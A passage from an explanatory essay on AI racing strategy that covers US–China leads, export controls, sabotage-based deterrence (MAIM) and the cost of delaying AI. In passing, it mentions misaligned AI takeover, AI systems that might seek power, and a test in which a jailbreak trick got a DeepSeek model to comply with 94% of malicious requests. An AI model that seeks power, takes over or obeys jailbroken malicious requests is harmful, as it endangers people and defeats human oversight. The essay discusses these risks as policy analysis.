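- They would use the lead to develop AI carefully and to bargain with rivals.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. A dictator with such a lead could also replace soldiers and police with obedient machines, which would remove the usual ways dictatorships end.

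A lead also matters for safety. Aschenbrenner expects that developers may need to pause for perhaps six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure they can control their systems. A country with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead probably couldn't.

He considers a treaty fanciful. Cold War arms control left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win the race with a secret crash programme. He would have the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the technology and rules on safety.

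### Export controls

The main tool for building a lead is restricting China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls, together with measures against copying, could put American models 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of AI computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips, but researchers also need chips to find better algorithms.

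China has ways around the controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies have also trained models on American chips rented in Southeast Asian data centres. The controls didn't cover rented chips until this November. Some companies also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this with American models.

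Anthropic answers the objection that controls push China to make its own chips by saying that Beijing was spending heavily on chipmaking years before the controls began and is still far behind. This is a fair point, although Anthropic competes with the companies the controls would hold back.

Export controls slow the rival without speeding up the leader, so they needn't make either side less careful, as a crash programme at home might. But they may increase hostility. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Suppose controls double the lead from 0.1 to 0.2. If enmity stays at 0.4, the safety level rises from 0.25 to 0.5, but if enmity also doubles, to 0.8, the safety level stays at 0.25.

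### Whether a lead would last

The present lead is much shorter than 12 months. In May 2026 Anthropic cited estimates that put American models at least several months ahead. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap has effectively closed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give several reasons to doubt that a long lead would last. The simplest is theft. They place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where only level five can stop a determined, well-funded state. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is poor and considers fixing it urgent, because China could otherwise steal a finished model instead of training its own.

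Theft is a particular problem for a country that wants to use its lead for safety, because it has to hold a powerful model while it runs tests. If a rival has a 3% chance of stealing the model each month, it has a 42% chance of stealing it within 18 months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that no single step in capability may be enough for dominance, and that a country might have to be many steps ahead of its rivals. An intelligence explosion could quickly turn a small lead into a large one, but they argue that it would also make loss of control more likely, in which case nobody would hold the advantage.

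Staying ahead is difficult to combine with safety work, because delaying development to make a system safer shortens the lead. If the United States is 18 months ahead and must stay 12 months ahead to be dominant, it can spend only six months on safety. If a two-month lead is enough for dominance, it can spend 16 months, but China would then have an even stronger reason to steal the model or attack before the safety tests were finished.

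### Whether the leader would use its lead for safety

Anthropic argues that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The American government's testing centre found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results are more relevant to misuse than to loss of control, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

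The American government has not followed a steady plan either. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced that it will pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. It also let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, then tightened controls again in November 2026. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner predicted trends in computing and energy better than he predicted politics, partly because he expected security policy to get stricter.

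American companies also compete with each other. If OpenAI is a month behind Anthropic, Anthropic can't safely stop for six months just because both are a year ahead of China. A national lead gives companies time for safety work only if they agree to share it or the government makes them. This is why the second of Amodei's three steps is a common standard among companies in democracies.

Even a leader that slowed down might spend the time on too narrow a problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and misaligned AI taking over is only one of them. The others are deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. Technical research on alignment might help with these, but preventing them also requires laws,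 institutions and agreements, which take time to develop and tend to get crowded out by a race.

The usefulness of technical research depends on developers' willingness to stop. Much of it tests models for dangerous abilities, which is of little use if the developer will release a model that fails.

### How rivals would react

The timing of Aschenbrenner's deal makes it hard to trust. In the preventive war example, B attacked because A would soon be too strong for anyone to hold it to its promises. China would be in B's position if it could see that America was about to win, and it would have little reason to believe an American promise of noninterference. Aschenbrenner recognizes the danger of a last-ditch attack and hopes the offer would prevent one. An offer made earlier, while China could still punish a broken promise, would be more credible.

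Talk of a race for national survival could also help to start one, as the forum post *Against Aschenbrenner* argues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point, and back it with a series of payoff tables in which only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. They start from the view of those who favor racing:

| Stage of the argument | Racing alone | Both holding back | Both racing | Holding back alone |
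|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favor racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a stag hunt. If we take its numbers literally, a country should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too.

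But in the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. Holding back becomes better only with the last change, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. That change assumes that cooperation works well, which someone who favors racing would dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to do so. Their argument is therefore strong against starting a race with a country that isn't yet racing, but much weaker against staying ahead of one that is.

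### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one great power tried to build an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project or threaten to. If every power knows this, none has much to gain from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war.

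A state could begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, and move on to open cyberattacks. As a last resort, it could bomb data centres or, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes, their power supplies.

The payoff example with a 15% chance of disaster shows how effective sabotage must be to deter a race. For side A, racing alone is worth 76.5 and mutual pausing is worth 50. If successful sabotage would leave A expecting only 8.5, the payoff for pausing while a rival races, then A does better to pause when sabotage has at least a 39% chance of success. But if sabotage merely returned both sides to where they were before, A would still expect at least 50 from trying, so the threat would deter it only if the failed project had been expensive. Spoiling a training run may therefore delay a rival without discouraging it from trying again.

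### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Deterrence usually requires a clear line and a believable threat against anyone who crosses it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the MAIM proposal doesn't yet meet these conditions. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* compares it with nuclear deterrence, where the line is a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. AI development has no such moment, because companies train one model after another, each somewhat better than the last.

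Detecting violations would be difficult even if governments agreed on a line that AI projects must not cross. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a bid for superintelligence, and spies see warning signs in 90% of such bids and 5% of ordinary projects. A project that shows the signs then has only about a 27% chance of being a real bid, so a government that attacked every time it saw them would hit an ordinary project nearly three times out of four.

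The danger of escalation grows if milder options stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies may use their own systems to find and fix security flaws, until neither hackers nor spies can do much damage. That would leave a missile strike on a nuclear power as the only threat. They also worry that governments would train AI systems to fight and police their rivals, which could make the systems more likely to seek power.

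In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each side reduce these dangers by making clear how it would respond to different provocations, building its AI data centres far from cities, and letting the other see some of what happens inside them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics of the proposal by stressing that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway. On this view, governments can make the threats more stable even though they can't prevent them.

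This is a good reply to someone who prefers an unrestrained race, since a race could provoke the same attacks without any agreed limits. It is less convincing as a prediction, because the threats work only if leaders on both sides take superintelligence seriously enough to risk war over it, and many may dismiss it until late. Leaders who did take it that seriously would also have a strong reason to negotiate.

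Sabotage would at best delay a rival, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let the rival do the same work at smaller, better-hidden sites.

### Combining these strategies with cooperation

Neither strategy rules out cooperation, and most of their supporters want some. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they would go best while the United States has a large lead. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for pacing AI development four months after the company published its case for a lead. The two positions are compatible because a group of developers that slows down on its own can gain only as much time as its lead over rivals.

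An agreement could also give deterrence the clear, verifiable limit it lacks. MIRI's draft treaty sets a numerical limit on training and lets inspectors check it, so each side would know what counts as a breach and would be less likely to attack an ordinary project by mistake. The threat of sabotage would also give each side a reason to comply, as in Plan A, where each power can destroy the other's chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence could allow time to find safer ways forward through cooperation, although they are unsure whether deterrence is worth the danger.

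Some ways of staying ahead or deterring rivals would combine badly with cooperation. A government that is secretly breaking into its rival's data centres will have trouble persuading the rival to admit its inspectors. A modest lead might help one side bargain, but pursuing an overwhelming lead would make a fair agreement harder to reach. The further ahead that side gets, the less it needs an agreement and the less its rival can trust it to keep one.

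### What delay would cost

Cooperation that slows AI down would also delay its benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safe advanced AI could cure diseases, slow aging and greatly speed up economic growth, and that, other things being equal, it is better to have these benefits sooner. If AI raised the world's annual growth rate from 3% to 10%, a one-year delay would leave the world about 6% poorer than without the delay, for as long as the faster growth lasted.

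The loss of life from delay is more serious. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, and a disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive. Each year of delay would then lose 30 million lives, while each percentage point of risk that the delay removed would save 80 million on average.

| Risk removed by a one-year delay | Expected lives saved from disaster | Lives lost while waiting | Net effect |
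|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 8 million | 30 million | 22 million lost |
| 0.375 points | 30 million | 30 million | None |
| 1 point | 80 million | 30 million | 50 million saved |
| 2 points | 160 million | 30 million | 130 million saved |

A year's delay is worthwhile here if it lowers the risk from, say, 15% to below about 14.6%. The case for delay would be stronger if the calculation included future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct.

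Longer delays are harder to justify, because the most useful safety work probably comes first. If the first year removed 2 points of risk and each later year removed half as much as the last, a third year would still save more lives than it lost, but a fourth would not. A thirty-year halt would lose 900 million lives, so it would have to remove more than 11 points of risk in total to make up for them.

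Decision-makers may weigh this differently. Suppose a leader has a 2% chance of dying in the next year, cares only about living to benefit from advanced AI, and thinks it carries a 15% risk of disaster. For that leader, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk by at least about 1.7 percentage points, more than four times the figure in the table.

Much therefore depends on how people use the time gained. Some supporters of fast development argue that alignment research advances mainly when researchers have more capable models to study, so a pause would achieve little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes half as fast, researchers have twice as long to work with each generation of models. This argument supports slowing development more than halting it. But a halt could still give legislatures and diplomats time, which they need regardless of how capable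 the models are.

A delay also gives an advantage to those who don't comply. Suppose a careful developer has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a reckless outsider has a 30% chance, and the outsider has a 10% chance of finishing first. The total risk is 16.5%. If a one-year delay by the careful developer raises the outsider's chance of finishing first to 20%, the careful developer has to cut its own risk by about 1.9 percentage points to keep the total the same. To make up for the 30 million lives as well, it has to cut its risk by about 2.3 points. If the outsider's chance had stayed at 10%, a cut of about 0.4 points would have been enough.

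A large lead or an agreement that includes the outsider could keep that chance from rising. Ordinary safety rules are much less likely to raise it than a year-long pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that AI safety measures would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt the American position.
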